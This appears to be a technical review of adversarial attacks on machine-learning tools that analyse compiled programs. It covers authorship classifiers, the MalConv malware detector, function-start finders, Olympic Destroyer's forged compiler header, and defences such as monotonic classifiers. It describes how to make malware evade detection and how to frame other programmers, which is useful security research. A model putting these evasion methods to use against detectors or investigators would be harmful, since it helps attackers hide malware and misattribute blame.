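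The resulting vector usually contains fractions, which Meng and colleagues round to the nearest whole number. If the merged value in the example rises by 0.7 on the rescaled axis, and the pair has a standard deviation of 1, the three counts become 3.7, 8.4 and 5.7, which round to 4, 8 and 6. The rounded counts no longer lie exactly on the straight lines, but a program can have them, unlike fractional counts.

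Many of the changes in such a vector are unnecessary. Meng and colleagues go through the changed features one at a time and restore each to its original value. If the forest's prediction is still wrong, the feature stays restored. For each remaining feature, they try the whole numbers between the original value and the new one, and keep the closest to the original that still produces a wrong prediction. This clean-up cut the average number of changed features in untargeted attacks from 80 to 10. The average had ranged from 57 to 107 depending on the number of authors, but afterwards it was between 9 and 11 in every setting, so causing an error in a classifier for 100 authors took hardly more changes than in one for 5. Meng and colleagues do not report how much each count had to change.

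### From the vector to a file

Meng and colleagues sort the features into batches by how hard they are to change, and the attack searches one batch at a time, starting with the easiest. The first batch holds the instruction features from ndisasm. Some of these come from parts of the file that the computer never loads when it runs the program. One such "instruction" was a fragment of the author's name. An attacker can therefore change many of the counts without touching any real code.

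The second batch holds the instruction features from radare2, most of which describe real code. To add one, Meng and colleagues inserted a new function containing the required instruction, in a form that radare2 would recognise as code. To remove one, they rearranged or replaced the original instructions so that the feature disappeared but the effect stayed the same. They made these edits with Dyninst, a toolkit for rewriting compiled programs. They had no method for changing the control-flow graph or the features of the decompiled code, so the search left both unchanged.

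After editing the file, the attackers extract its features again with the classifier's own tools and run the forest on them, which catches any side effects of the edits. If the forest gives the wrong answer they wanted, the attack is over. Otherwise they move on to the next batch.

For one classifier with 30 authors, Meng and colleagues report that a search that could change any feature cut the accuracy of both the network and the forest to 0%, but its vectors contained hundreds of changes and would have been difficult to match with a real file. When they limited the search to the ndisasm instructions, the forest's accuracy fell from 90% to 45%. When they added the radare2 instructions, it fell to 7%.

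Changes to the output of ndisasm alone thus made the forest misclassify half of the files it had classified correctly. This fits the fact that a large share of the features Caliskan and colleagues selected came from ndisasm. It also explains why the order of the batches matters to an attacker, who can often stop before altering any code that runs.

### Results for 5 to 100 authors

Meng and colleagues attacked every test program that the forest had attributed correctly. They made one untargeted attempt per program, plus one targeted attempt for each wrong author, or 99 targeted attempts per program in the largest setting. The table adds two figures calculated from their results. The first is accuracy under attack, from the formula given earlier. The second, in the last column, is the average number of people the attacker could imitate with one program, calculated by multiplying the targeted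 success rate by the number of wrong authors.

| Authors | Ordinary accuracy | Untargeted success | Accuracy under attack | Targeted success | People imitated per program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 88% | 12% | 88% | 3.5 of 4 |
| 15 | 100% | 93% | 7% | 51% | 7 of 14 |
| 30 | 89% | 98% | 2% | 47% | 14 of 29 |
| 50 | 86% | 100% | 0% | 31% | 15 of 49 |
| 100 | 82% | 100% | 0% | 14% | 14 of 99 |

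Accuracy under attack is below random guessing in every row except the one for 15 authors, where the two are about equal. The 2% accuracy for 30 authors is lower than the 7% in the worked example. Meng and colleagues do not explain the difference, but the example seems to describe a single classifier, while the figures in the table are averages over five.

Untargeted attacks succeed more often as the number of authors grows. Meng and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of wrong answers, any of which counts as a success. Targeted attacks are harder with more authors, because the target's score has to exceed more people's scores.

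The targeted success rate falls from 88% to 14% as the number of authors grows from 5 to 100, so an attacker who wants to frame a particular rival has a much smaller chance in the larger group. But the larger group gives more choice to an attacker who would be content to frame any one of several people, because the number of people whom an attacker could imitate with one program (last column) rises from 3.5 to about 14 and then stays there.

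These averages don't show whether the risk is evenly spread. With 100 authors, each program might imitate a different set of 14 people, or most programs might imitate the same 14. In the second case, a few programmers would face a high risk of false accusation and the rest almost none. Meng and colleagues do not report how often each author was successfully imitated.

The row for 5 authors also needs some caution because it rests on about 25 programs, from one test program per author and five repetitions. Untargeted attacks succeeded on 88% of them, or about 22 programs, and targeted attacks had the same success rate. A successful targeted attack also counts as an untargeted success, because the label is wrong either way. The 12% of programs that could not be given any wrong label therefore account for all the targeted failures, so it seems the attacker could make each remaining program pass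 for the work of any of the other four authors.

The best-known figures from the experiment, 96% for untargeted attacks and 46% for targeted ones, are unweighted averages of the five rows, so the 100 or so targeted attempts in the smallest setting count as much as the roughly 40,000 in the largest. If every author had one test program, pooling all the attempts would give about 99% for untargeted attacks and 20% for targeted ones. Hiding an author was therefore easier than the usual figures suggest, and imitating a chosen author was harder.

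### Random changes, and why some attacks failed

To find out how much of the success was due to the search method, Meng and colleagues also tried changing features at random. Each attempt changed 2 to 20 features, and they allowed 5,000 attempts per program, far more than the roughly 200 vectors that Carlini and Wagner's method needed.

The attack performed poorly when the random changes ignored correlations between features, because many of the resulting vectors did not correspond to any real program. Random changes that moved correlated features together did much better, with what Meng and colleagues call a decent success rate for untargeted attacks. Carlini and Wagner's method and projected gradient descent, both of which follow the slope of the network's scores, did better still.

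For an attacker who only wanted to hide, knowing which features go together helped a great deal, and sophisticated mathematics helped somewhat less. This makes the classifier's weakness more serious than the success of the full attack alone would suggest. However, the random attacker still tested every candidate against the real forest and stopped at the first that worked, so the result does not show that one random change to a program would probably fool the classifier.

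In targeted attacks, random changes rarely succeeded, even when they respected the correlations. A random search will often find a vector that doesn't look like Ann's, because there are many of them. Far fewer vectors look more like Carol's than like anyone else's, so finding one takes some guidance.

The published success rates are supposed to combine all of these methods, but Meng reports the same rates in the dissertation, which describes only Carlini and Wagner's method. Either the other methods did not fool the classifier on any additional programs, or the later version of the paper kept the earlier figures.

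Meng and colleagues also looked at why attacks failed. Every failure occurred because they could not find a suitable vector. When they found one, they could always edit the file so that it received the intended label. All the failed untargeted attacks, and about 34% of the failed targeted ones, failed because of the control-flow and decompiled-code features that the attack did not change. In the remaining targeted failures, the search found no vector that both produced the chosen label and corresponded to a real program. They think a better account of how features depend on one another would help here.

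The attack never tried to change the control-flow and decompiled-code features, so their robustness is untested. They did protect some programs against an attacker who could change only instructions. In the two largest settings, they protected none, even though the forest still received their original values.

### How far the results reach

All five classifiers used the same method, and all the programs were small contest entries by single authors, compiled without optimisation and with their symbols intact. Some of the features that the attack changed came from the names of functions and data objects. Stripping the symbols would remove some of the classifier's clues and some of the attacker's opportunities, and the experiment does not show which loss would matter more.

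The effect of optimisation is also hard to predict. Caliskan and colleagues found optimised contest programs harder to attribute, as did Ali and colleagues. But in other chapters of the dissertation, Meng predicted an author for each block of instructions in software written by several people, and found unoptimised code harder. One reason seems to be that unoptimised code contains more of the standard instructions that the compiler puts at the start and end of every function. Another is that optimisation often copies a function into several places, which gives the classifier more examples of its author's work.

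These block-by-block classifiers reached 71% accuracy for 700 authors. Meng and colleagues did not test how well the classifiers resist attack, but they expect them to be much harder to fool, because an attacker would have to change features inside individual blocks, whereas many of the edits described above create new blocks.

Meng and colleagues give their attacker full knowledge, but they point out that an attacker without it could easily learn which features are correlated from any similar collection of programs. They did not measure how well an attacker would do without the forest to check candidates against, and that attacker might do considerably worse.

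A more basic doubt is whether the altered programs still behave like the originals. Meng and colleagues explain why each kind of edit should leave the program's behaviour unchanged. For example, bytes in a part of the file that is never loaded into memory cannot affect what the program does. But neither the paper nor the dissertation reports running the altered programs and comparing their output with that of the originals.

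The arguments for the individual edits are sound, and Dyninst is a mature tool, so most of the files probably did work. But rewriting a binary can introduce errors that those arguments don't cover, such as a reference that still points to the old location of moved code. The 96% figure is the share of programs that received a wrong label. The share that also still worked could be lower, and measuring it would require running the files.

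The attack does better on the requirement that most of the original author's code should remain. It changes an average of ten features, which leaves most of that code in place, so the original author is still the correct answer. An altered file may not look ordinary to an analyst, though, because Dyninst leaves visible traces, including extra sections of code and jumps into them from the original code. Legitimate tools that protect programs against attack also use Dyninst, so these traces do not prove tampering, but they would give an investigator a reason to be suspicious of the attribution.

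The classifier in these experiments always named an author. Meng mentions a third type of attack, which lowers the classifier's confidence until it gives no answer, but leaves it aside because most authorship classifiers lack that option. The clean-up step removes every change that it can while keeping the prediction wrong, so the wrong author probably wins the vote by a narrow margin. A confidence threshold like the one that Caliskan and colleagues tried might therefore turn many successful imitations into refusals. That would protect the person whom the attacker wants to frame, but a refusal would still suit an author who only wants to remain unidentified. An attacker who knew about the threshold could also keep more of the changes and aim for a larger margin.

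### Attacks on source-code authorship

Some tests of classifiers that identify authors from source code fill gaps in the work on binaries. *Recognizing and Imitating Programmer Style* (Simko, Zettlemoyer and Kohno, 2018) found that non-experts could defeat such a classifier by changing code by hand. According to Meng and colleagues, the 28 participants included students and professional developers, and the classifier could tell 250 authors apart with 98% accuracy. Each participant received code by two programmers and tried to make the first programmer's code look like the second's. The classifier failed to identify the real author in 80% of cases and attributed the code to the second programmer in 70%.

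Participants copied whole lines from the second programmer's code, renamed variables, changed the spacing, swapped library calls and replaced one type of loop with another. They usually changed only a few lines at a time and did not need to understand what the program did.

Meng and colleagues found that imitating an author became much harder as the number of authors known to the classifier grew, whereas Simko and colleagues saw no clear connection. Meng and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of targets, because Simko and colleagues tested only five however many authors the classifier knew, while Meng and colleagues tested every possible target. This does not fully explain the difference, because a sample of five targets should also become harder to imitate as authors are added. The difference may have more to do with the way people forge code. Someone who copies whole lines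 from the target brings in many of the target's habits at once, while the automatic attack makes as few changes as it can.

Quiring, Maier and Rieck automated the attack on source code in *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning* (2019). They collected 1,632 C++ programs by 204 Code Jam contestants and attacked two classifiers, a random forest by Caliskan and colleagues and a neural network by Abuhamad and colleagues. Their attacker could submit programs and see the classifier's score for each author, but knew nothing about the features, the training data or the type of model.

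The researchers wrote 36 transformations that change a program's style but are meant to preserve its behaviour, such as turning a "for" loop into a "while" loop or replacing one way of printing text with another. They chose among them using Monte-Carlo tree search, which is also used by programs that play Go. The search tries sequences of up to five transformations, checks how each sequence affects the classifier's scores, and spends more time on the promising ones. It then applies the best first transformation and searches again from the resulting program. Each step changes the program itself, so the attack never has to convert a feature vector back into a file.

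Accuracy fell from 90% to about 1% for the forest and from 88% to about 1% for the network. For targeted attacks, Quiring and colleagues tried to make code by each of 20 programmers look like the work of each of the others. With two samples of the target's code to borrow from, they succeeded in 77% of cases against the forest and 81% against the network. Without any samples, they still succeeded in 71% and 69%. Almost anyone could imitate many of the 20, but two were much harder to imitate when the classifier was the forest.

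These rates are far above the 14% that Meng and colleagues reached with 100 authors, even though Quiring and colleagues' attacker knew less and the classifiers distinguished twice as many people. The comparison is rough because the features and programs differ. Quiring and colleagues probably did better partly because they could change a program's structure, which Meng and colleagues did not, and partly because they did not try to limit the number of changed features. Most of their untargeted attacks on the forest altered about half of its features, although they usually added, removed or changed fewer than five lines of code.

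Quiring and colleagues also tested an attacker who had no access to the classifier and instead trained a substitute on other programs by the same people. Against the forest, 52% of the imitations succeeded. Meng and colleagues report no comparable figure, because in their experiments the substitute used the same training data as the target and the attacker could check every candidate against the target.

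Quiring and colleagues ran every program before and after the attack on the test input that the contest supplies for each problem. The output was always the same. They note that this does not prove that the programs behave identically in every situation, for instance when the computer runs out of memory. They also showed 15 students and professionals a mixture of original and altered programs. The participants classified 60% of them correctly, where guessing would have given 50%. Meng and colleagues took their programs from the same contest, so they could also have compared outputs on the test input.

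An author with the source code could make such changes before compiling, but Meng and colleagues doubt that the changes would work equally well against a binary classifier, because many would not survive compilation. A "for" loop and the equivalent "while" loop, for example, may compile to much the same machine code. A different choice of library function is more likely to survive, because the call remains in the binary. Meng and colleagues' own attack also inserted function calls more often than anything else.

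## Features that do not measure what they claim to

The ndisasm features were the easiest to change in the 2018 attack because many of them came from parts of the file that never run. The fault was in the tools that turn a file into counts for the model.

### A file name decoded as a multiplication

One feature counted the instruction "imul ebp,[fs:rsi+hexadecimal], dword hexadecimal", which multiplies a value from memory by a constant and puts the result in the register ebp. Caliskan and colleagues' tools replace specific numbers with the word "hexadecimal". To remove this feature from a program, Meng and colleagues traced it to bytes in .strtab, a section that holds the text of symbol names for debuggers. The bytes were part of the source file's name, 1835486_1481492_paladin8.cpp, which contains the author's handle, paladin8.

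Meng and colleagues give the text as "in8.cpp", but the eight bytes they list spell "din8.cpp". Intel machine code has a meaning for almost every byte value, and these eight also happen to form a valid instruction:

| Bytes (hexadecimal) | As text | As part of an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | d | use the memory segment fs |
| 69 | i | imul, multiply by a constant |
| 6E | n | put the result in ebp and take the address from rsi |
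| 38 | 8 | add this number to the address |
| 2E 63 70 70 | .cpp | the constant to multiply by |

The tools replaced the last two items with "hexadecimal", so only the letters "din" affected the feature. Other text with those letters, such as "reading input", could produce the same feature if the disassembler started an instruction at the d. The feature was still a useful clue to the author, apparently because the contest files had their authors' handles in their names. The test programs came from the same contest, so testing on them could not expose the fault. An investigator's file would rarely contain such a name, and a stripped file has no .strtab section at all.

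ndisasm produced the false instruction because it decodes every byte in order, so symbol names, stored text and headers all come out as instructions. radare2, which tries to decode only code, would have skipped .strtab.

Overwriting the file name removes the feature without affecting what the program does. Adding a feature can be just as easy. Meng and colleagues made ndisasm report "or [rax],ebp" by putting the instruction's two bytes in a new section that the computer never loads. They concluded that designers need to check that extracted features match their definitions and should take instruction features only from real code.

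When Ali and colleagues limited ndisasm to real code, the classifier's accuracy fell by 14 percentage points but stayed well above chance. The classifier therefore relied partly on real code, but also a good deal on the rest of the file.

Features taken only from code do not necessarily describe instructions. When an instruction loads the address of stored text, radare2 prints the text next to the instruction, and the classifier's tools turned that text into a feature too. One of the "instruction" features that Meng and colleagues added to a program was the string "number.in".

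### Raw bytes and file headers

A model that reads the file directly avoids the disassembler's mistakes but can make similar ones. MalConv is a neural network that takes up to the first two megabytes of a Windows program and scores how likely the program is to be malicious. It represents each byte by eight numbers learned during training, and it is given no labels showing which bytes are code.

Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries*, examined a version of MalConv that reads one megabyte. They used integrated gradients, a method that divides a model's score among its inputs. It compares the real input x with a neutral baseline x′, and moves from one to the other in small steps. If f is the model's score, the contribution of input i is

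contribution of i = (x_i − x′_i) × average slope of f with respect to x_i along the way

The contributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the network's scores for the file and for the baseline. The baseline has to be a file in which the network detects no sign of malware. Demetrio and colleagues chose an empty file, because the network gave a file full of zeros a 20% probability of being malicious.

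For the malware analysed, the main headers contributed more to the score than the sections that hold the code and data. Even the DOS header had some influence, although Windows keeps it only for compatibility with DOS. Modern Windows needs just two values from it, a marker at the start and the location of the real header.

Demetrio and colleagues then used the network's gradient to change only the 58 bytes between those two values. The detector classified 52 of 60 modified malicious files as harmless. The sample is small, and the attacker had full access to the network. But nothing in those 58 bytes affects how harmful a program is on modern Windows, so they should not have affected the detector's output.

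Earlier attacks on MalConv had also used bytes that do not affect the program. In *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2018), Kolosnjaji, Demontis and colleagues used the gradient to choose bytes to add at the end of the file. According to Demetrio and colleagues, Kreuk and colleagues also filled unused space between sections. These attacks showed that MalConv was easy to fool, but did not make clear why.

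It is less clear that a detector should ignore the other headers, because they describe how Windows should load each section. Some malware detectors use header data on purpose. Demetrio and colleagues consider MalConv's reliance on these headers misleading, but their attack tested only the DOS header.

### Where a function begins

Many function similarity tools must first find where each function starts, and they never compare the functions they miss. Compilers usually start functions at addresses that are multiples of 16 and fill the gaps between functions with a repeated byte. The processor never runs this padding, but it is a convenient sign that a function follows.

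Springer, Schmitz and colleagues (2025), in *Padding Matters*, suspected that some learned tools were detecting the padding instead of the functions. One was a recurrent neural network (RNN), which reads the file as a sequence of bytes. Of the functions it found in the Chromium browser that had the relevant records, only 39% began with an instruction sequence from its training data, so it was probably using some other clue.

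They tested this by replacing the padding in Chromium with random bytes, which does not affect how the program runs. They measured the results with the F1 score:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is precision, the share of reported function starts that are real, and R is recall, the share of real starts that the tool reports. With random padding, the RNN had a precision of 62% and a recall of 11%, so its F1 was 19%. The table gives F1 for the 64-bit version of Chromium. It also gives the time each tool took on the unaltered program, averaged over the 32-bit and 64-bit versions where both ran.

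| Tool | Method | F1, original padding | F1, random padding | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | learned from bytes | 84.7% | 19.0% | 7 minutes |
| XDA | learned from bytes | 87.0% | 11.5% | 1.4 hours |
| DeepDi | learned from instructions | 97.0% | 65.7% | 16 seconds |
| Nucleus | hand-written rules | 88.5% | 29.7% | 13 minutes |
| SMDA | hand-written rules | 95.5% | 88.6% | 36 hours |
| Ghidra | hand-written rules | 92.5% | 92.3% | 7 hours |
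| IDA Pro | hand-written rules | 98.4% | 94.1% | 9 hours |

XDA and DeepDi ran on a different computer with a graphics processor, so the times are only roughly comparable. The XDA figures are for a version that Springer and colleagues improved by correcting an error in its training labels.

The RNN and XDA relied mainly on the padding. Replacing it with random bytes required no knowledge of either model, so almost anyone could exploit this fault. Some malware already has unusual padding. Springer and colleagues found that the malware wineloader pads with the byte for a return instruction, though they could not tell whether its makers did this on purpose.

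Random padding bytes can cause errors in Nucleus, even though it has no learned model and its method of finding functions should not depend on padding. Nucleus decodes the program from start to finish, much as ndisasm does, and treats these bytes as instructions. An instruction that begins in the padding can include the first bytes of the next function, so Nucleus puts the start of that function in the wrong place. The fault comes from the disassembly, so replacing a learned model with rules would not remove it.

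Springer and colleagues also trained the RNN on programs with random padding. It then scored only 36% on the original 64-bit Chromium and 38% on the altered version. On the Conti ransomware, a much smaller program, it scored about 75% with either kind of padding, so it must have learned something about functions other than their padding. What it learned may have been specific to one compiler, because the training programs and Conti were built with versions of Microsoft's compiler, while Google built Chromium with a different one.

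Bundt, Davinroy and colleagues (2022), in *Black-box Attacks Against Neural Binary Function Detection*, chose the misleading bytes more carefully. They compiled a large collection of Linux programs in many ways and looked for byte sequences that XDA and DeepDi often misjudged. One was a single instruction that moves the stack pointer by eight bytes, which is common at the start of a function. In the program gcal, it also occurs before calls with more than six arguments, and DeepDi reported more than 3,000 functions there that did not exist.

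Next, the researchers recompiled programs with a four-byte gap at the end of each function. Filling the gaps with instructions that do nothing made little difference. When they used misleading sequences instead, DeepDi's median F1 fell below 25% at every optimisation level tested, although none of the added bytes ever ran. In one library, DeepDi found 4 of 6,679 functions. IDA Pro's results hardly changed.

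DeepDi decides whether a function starts at a given instruction by looking at that instruction and the three on either side. This probably explains why unused bytes just before a function can mislead it, even though it tries to discard invalid instructions first. Bundt and colleagues needed only to submit files and read the results to find misleading byte sequences. When they trained XDA on these sequences, its F1 on files containing them rose from 20% to 94%, but a new search for sequences lowered it to 49%. The extra training also reduced F1 on a set of ordinary programs from 92% to 81%.

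### Finding faults without an attack

Researchers can also find such faults by studying the data. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) examined the Code Jam source files that Quiring and colleagues had used for their attack. They compared each contestant's files with one another and found that most contestants copy the same personal template into every solution to save time. Much of the template often goes unused, and a classifier can learn to recognise this unused code instead of the way the contestant solves a problem.

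Arp and colleagues wrote a tool that removes unused code and used it to test the two authorship methods that Quiring and colleagues had attacked. When they removed the unused code only from the test files, accuracy fell by 48% for both methods. When they also removed it from the training files and retrained the classifiers, accuracy was only 6% below its original level for Abuhamad and colleagues' network and 7% below for Caliskan and colleagues' classifier.

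The 48% shows how heavily the original classifiers relied on unused code. The smaller losses show that other features could replace most of what that code contributed. A designer who finds a bad feature should therefore retrain without it before deciding that the tool needs it.

Compilers usually keep a function that another file might call, so some unused code would survive in a binary. Even if radare2 correctly identified such a function as code, an instruction feature taken from it might not reflect how the function's author solves problems.

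Arp and colleagues also applied explanation methods, which estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction, to other security tools. They trained an Android malware detector on harmless apps from Google Play and malicious apps from Chinese app stores. One of the five strongest signs of a harmless app was the address play.google.com, so the detector had partly learned to tell the stores apart. When all the apps came from Google Play, it detected 85% of the malware, down from 96%.

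The explanations were harder to use for VulDeePecker, a neural network that looks for security flaws in source code. The parts of the code that most influenced its decisions included brackets, commas and numbers that often gave the size of a buffer. Arp and colleagues already suspected the buffer sizes because they had read some of the training examples and noticed that certain sizes occurred almost only in safe code. They then trained a much simpler model on sequences of three tokens. At the same rate of false alarms, it found 96% of the flaws, while VulDeePecker found 82%. This made it more likely that VulDeePecker was combining telltale tokens instead of following what the code did.

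An explanation is most useful when its inputs are easy to understand. The problem is easy to see when a classifier treats play.google.com as a sign of a harmless app or relies on an unused byte in the DOS header. An explanation of the authorship classifier might have ranked the imul instruction highly, but people would expect such a classifier to use instructions. Meng and colleagues discovered the file name because they had to find the feature's bytes to remove it.

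An attack can also show that changing a feature is enough to change the label, which an explanation cannot. Demetrio and colleagues' explanation gave the most weight to headers other than the DOS header, yet changing the DOS header alone fooled MalConv in most cases. An attacker usually stops after succeeding, so other faults may remain undiscovered. An explanation can rank all of a file's inputs at once, including those an attacker cannot change. Neither method can show how much accuracy depends on a fault.

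### Parsing first, and what it costs

The most direct remedy is to parse the file before measuring it, and to count instructions only in the parts that a disassembler such as radare2 identifies as code. A designer can also discard sections that the computer never loads, and replace the unused bytes of the DOS header with standard values. Padding is harder to clean up because identifying it requires knowing where functions begin and end, and a tool built to find function starts does not have that information in advance.

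Testing on stripped files shows how much a classifier depends on symbol names. The 2018 classifier lost 24 percentage points in both the original study and the replication. But stripping leaves headers, padding and stored text in the file, so a classifier that does well on stripped files may still rely on these features.

For this reason, designers should also trace the most influential features back to the bytes that produced them. For each feature, they can list where it occurs in a few files, check which section each occurrence is in, and read the bytes there. An analyst could check all 53 features that Caliskan and colleagues selected. A network that reads raw bytes has no list of features to check, but a method like integrated gradients can show which parts of a file to inspect.

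Careful parsing takes time, and a parser can miss code that a simpler tool would include. In Bundt and colleagues' tests on ordinary Linux programs, IDA Pro found 84% of functions on average, while XDA found 96%. Almost everything IDA Pro reported was a real function, but a forensic tool that relied on it would leave the 16% it missed out of its measurements. Malware can be even harder to parse. Springer and colleagues found that IDA Pro and Ghidra disagreed about large parts of a Urausy malware sample, and that both missed some real functions.

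A parser also cannot remove everything that never runs. Bundt and colleagues admit that a defender could easily detect the bytes they added. But an attacker could put such bytes behind a jump whose constant outcome is hard to work out in advance, and no general procedure can identify all such dead code. Removing the obvious cases still prevents accidental faults like the paladin8 feature and makes a deliberate attack harder.

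An attacker can also give the parser false information. Most binary analysis tools treat function symbols as reliable evidence of where code is. Meng and colleagues added instructions to a file and made radare2 decode them by creating a symbol that pointed to them. Stripping the file before analysis would remove the false symbol but also the genuine ones, so the disassembler would have to find functions without symbols.

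## Features an attacker can change cheaply

A feature can measure exactly what it is supposed to measure and still be a poor basis for a forensic conclusion. For example, calls to library functions help to show who wrote a program because programmers have favourites, but anyone can insert a call. Meng and colleagues see this as the main lesson of their attack. They want designers to consider a feature's trustworthiness, meaning how hard it would be for an attacker to change the property it measures. They count function calls, symbols, stored data and instructions among the features that are too easy to change.

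Ordinary feature selection does not account for how easily an attacker can change a feature. Information gain depends only on how a feature varies across the training programs, so it can rank two features equally even if one takes a second to change and the other takes a week.

### What the attackers changed

For the classifier with 30 authors, Meng and colleagues counted how often their untargeted attacks used each type of edit.

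| Edit | Effect on features | Times used |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a call to a function | adds | 586 |
| Disguise the loading of a symbol or stored data | removes | 292 |
| Insert other instructions in a new function | adds | 196 |
| Reorder or separate existing instructions | removes | 193 |
| Disguise a call to a named function | removes | 115 |
| Add bytes to a section that the computer never loads | adds | 102 |
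| Overwrite bytes in debugging sections | removes | 85 |
| Insert stored data | adds | 68 |
| Insert a symbol | adds | 45 |

The rows add up to 1,682 edits, and 685 of them (about 41%) removed or disguised a feature. Meng and colleagues do not calculate this sum, and some rows may overlap. For example, disguising a call involves disguising the loading of an address, and inserting data involves inserting an instruction that loads it. Counting each such pair once would put the share between 36% and 44%.

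Most of these removals hid part of the program rather than deleting it. After an attacker disguises a call, the program still calls the same function, but the disassembler can no longer identify that function, so the feature disappears from the vector.

Meng and colleagues conclude from the 586 inserted calls that the classifier relied heavily on calls to identify authors. The counts also depend on which edits were available, and there were none for control flow.

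### What each change costs

What each edit requires suggests a rough order of difficulty, although Meng and colleagues did not measure it. The names that debuggers use are the easiest to change, because the program does not need them to run. Stored text is next, since an attacker can add a new string and an instruction that loads it, but has to keep any text that the program displays. Inserting a library call takes more work, because the file also needs entries that tell the system where to find the function. Removing an instruction from real code is harder still, because the attacker has to check whether neighbouring instructions depend on each other and may have to move code to make room for a replacement. Control flow is probably the hardest to change, although the attack did not test this.

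The difficulty also depends on whether the attacker is adding something or changing or removing what is already there. An attacker can add a symbol for a function in a shared library, but renaming a symbol that the program needs stops the program from loading. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) describes a similar difference for Windows malware. Off-the-shelf tools can add sections to a file automatically, but removing an imported function requires the source code, which criminals who buy malware as a service may not have.

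### A forged compiler record

In February 2018, a destructive program now known as Olympic Destroyer attacked computers connected with the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. The security company Kaspersky examined a server in a nearby hotel and published its analysis on its research site, Securelist. It found that the file-wiping component had a Rich header identical to one in earlier malware by the Lazarus group, which researchers have linked to North Korea.

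Microsoft's linker, which joins the compiled parts of a program, writes a list called the Rich header near the start of most Windows programs. The list records which tools and versions produced the parts, and how many parts each produced. According to SecurityWeek, a trade publication, no other file in Kaspersky's database had the same fingerprint as the Lazarus files. A classifier that ranked features by information gain would have given this header a high rank.

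The header listed tools from Visual Studio 6. But the program's start-up code comes only with Visual Studio 2010, and the file referred to a Windows library that did not exist when Visual Studio 6 was current. The analysts built an almost identical program with the 2010 tools and got a completely different header. They concluded that someone had copied the header from a Lazarus file. They also found another version of the wiper, apparently compiled just after the attack on the hotels, with a header that looked genuine. They think its makers were in a hurry and forgot to forge the header.

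Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* reports that the match led researchers to a preliminary conclusion that Lazarus was responsible. According to Securelist, the match seemed too good to be true from the start, so Kaspersky did not publicly name a group. CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)* records that in October 2020 the UK government blamed Russia for cyber attacks on the Games.

This forgery targeted human analysts, so it doesn't show how often a learned classifier would be fooled. But it is a real case of someone altering a binary to frame a particular group, which the authorship experiments only simulate. The header was easy to forge because the program still ran with a false one. The start-up code was harder to forge because it was part of the running program, and matching it to the header would have meant rebuilding the wiper with old tools. A forensic tool can therefore check whether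 features that are easy to forge agree with those that are hard to forge, and warn the analyst when they don't.

### Text from a video game

Cylance's antivirus product had a similar weakness. In July 2019 the security company Skylight Cyber reported that it could make the product accept malware by attaching text from a video game. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) puts the reported success rate at about 85%, while Cylance's own tests found 50%. According to CERT, an attacker would need little effort at either rate and would not have to rewrite the malware.

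Skylight tested 384 malicious files. According to SecurityWeek, many scores moved from −900 (clearly malicious) to 900 (harmless). The files still contained the malicious content, but the game's text outweighed it in the model's scoring.

Cylance disputed that the bypass was universal. According to SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass*, the company said the technique got past one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances.

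Cylance added checks for tampering to the parser, changed the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected these changes to stop the published attack and make similar ones harder, but thought the remaining features almost certainly still left an attacker enough freedom to succeed. It based this judgment on attacks against neural networks in other fields, and knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files would limit such attacks.

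### Scores that additions cannot lower

Game text could hide malware from Cylance's model because it counted in a file's favour. A monotonic classifier lets nothing count in a file's favour. If f is the malice score, then

f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever x ≤ x′ in every feature

Suppose a detector uses two features, the number of calls that encrypt files and the number of strings from a popular game. An ordinary model might compute

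score = 2 × encryption calls − game strings

and report malware at a score of 3 or more. A malicious program with two encryption calls and no game strings scores 4. If its author adds two game strings, the score drops to 2 and the program passes. In a monotonic version of this model, no weight can be negative, so the weight of the game strings becomes 0. The program scores 4 however many strings its author adds. The attacker now has to remove or disguise an encryption call.

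The same restriction can cause false alarms on legitimate software. A backup program with two encryption calls and two game strings scores 2 in the ordinary model but 4 in the monotonic one, which therefore classifies it as malware. Raising the threshold to 5 would prevent this error, but the monotonic model would then miss the malicious program.

The guarantee holds only if additions to the file never reduce a feature's value. Counts usually meet this condition, but proportions do not. If 10 of a program's 100 strings contain web addresses, adding 100 strings without any halves the proportion from 10% to 5%, so an attacker could easily fool a monotonic model that used this proportion.

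Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) proposed monotonic classification for malware in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, and trained and tested it on over a million programs. Their classifier detected 62% of malware while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless files. That was about 13% lower than the detection rate of an ordinary classifier with unrestricted features, so the ordinary classifier must have detected about 71% or 75%, depending on whether the 13% is relative or in percentage points.

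The same idea suits detectors that run a program and record what it does. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* proposes a model in which each new line in the record can only increase the probability that the program is malicious, so a program cannot lower that probability by following a harmful action with harmless ones.

### Features an attacker has to keep

An attacker can still evade a monotonic classifier by removing features. Tong and colleagues (2019) addressed this with conserved features, which an attacker cannot remove without breaking the malicious function. For example, a malicious PDF file that does its harm through a script has to contain one. But a feature is only conserved if the tool can recognise the property in every form. Ransomware has to encrypt files, but it may not have to use a call that the disassembler can name.

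Chen and colleagues (2021) trained ensembles of decision trees to account for how hard each feature is for an attacker to change. Each feature can have one limit on how far an attacker could raise it and another on how far the attacker could lower it. Suppose the attacker could add up to 100 game strings to the earlier malicious program but disguise only one encryption call. Training would then treat the program as if it could have anywhere from 0 to 100 game strings and one or two encryption calls. A rule such as "harmless if there are more than five game strings" would look unreliable because the attacker could easily satisfy it, while a rule based on encryption calls would look better.

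*Adversarial Robustness with Nonuniform Perturbations* applies a related approach to neural networks. During training, it lets some features change more than others, based on the features' correlations and importance. It reports greater robustness to realistic attacks on malware classification, credit scoring and spam detection.

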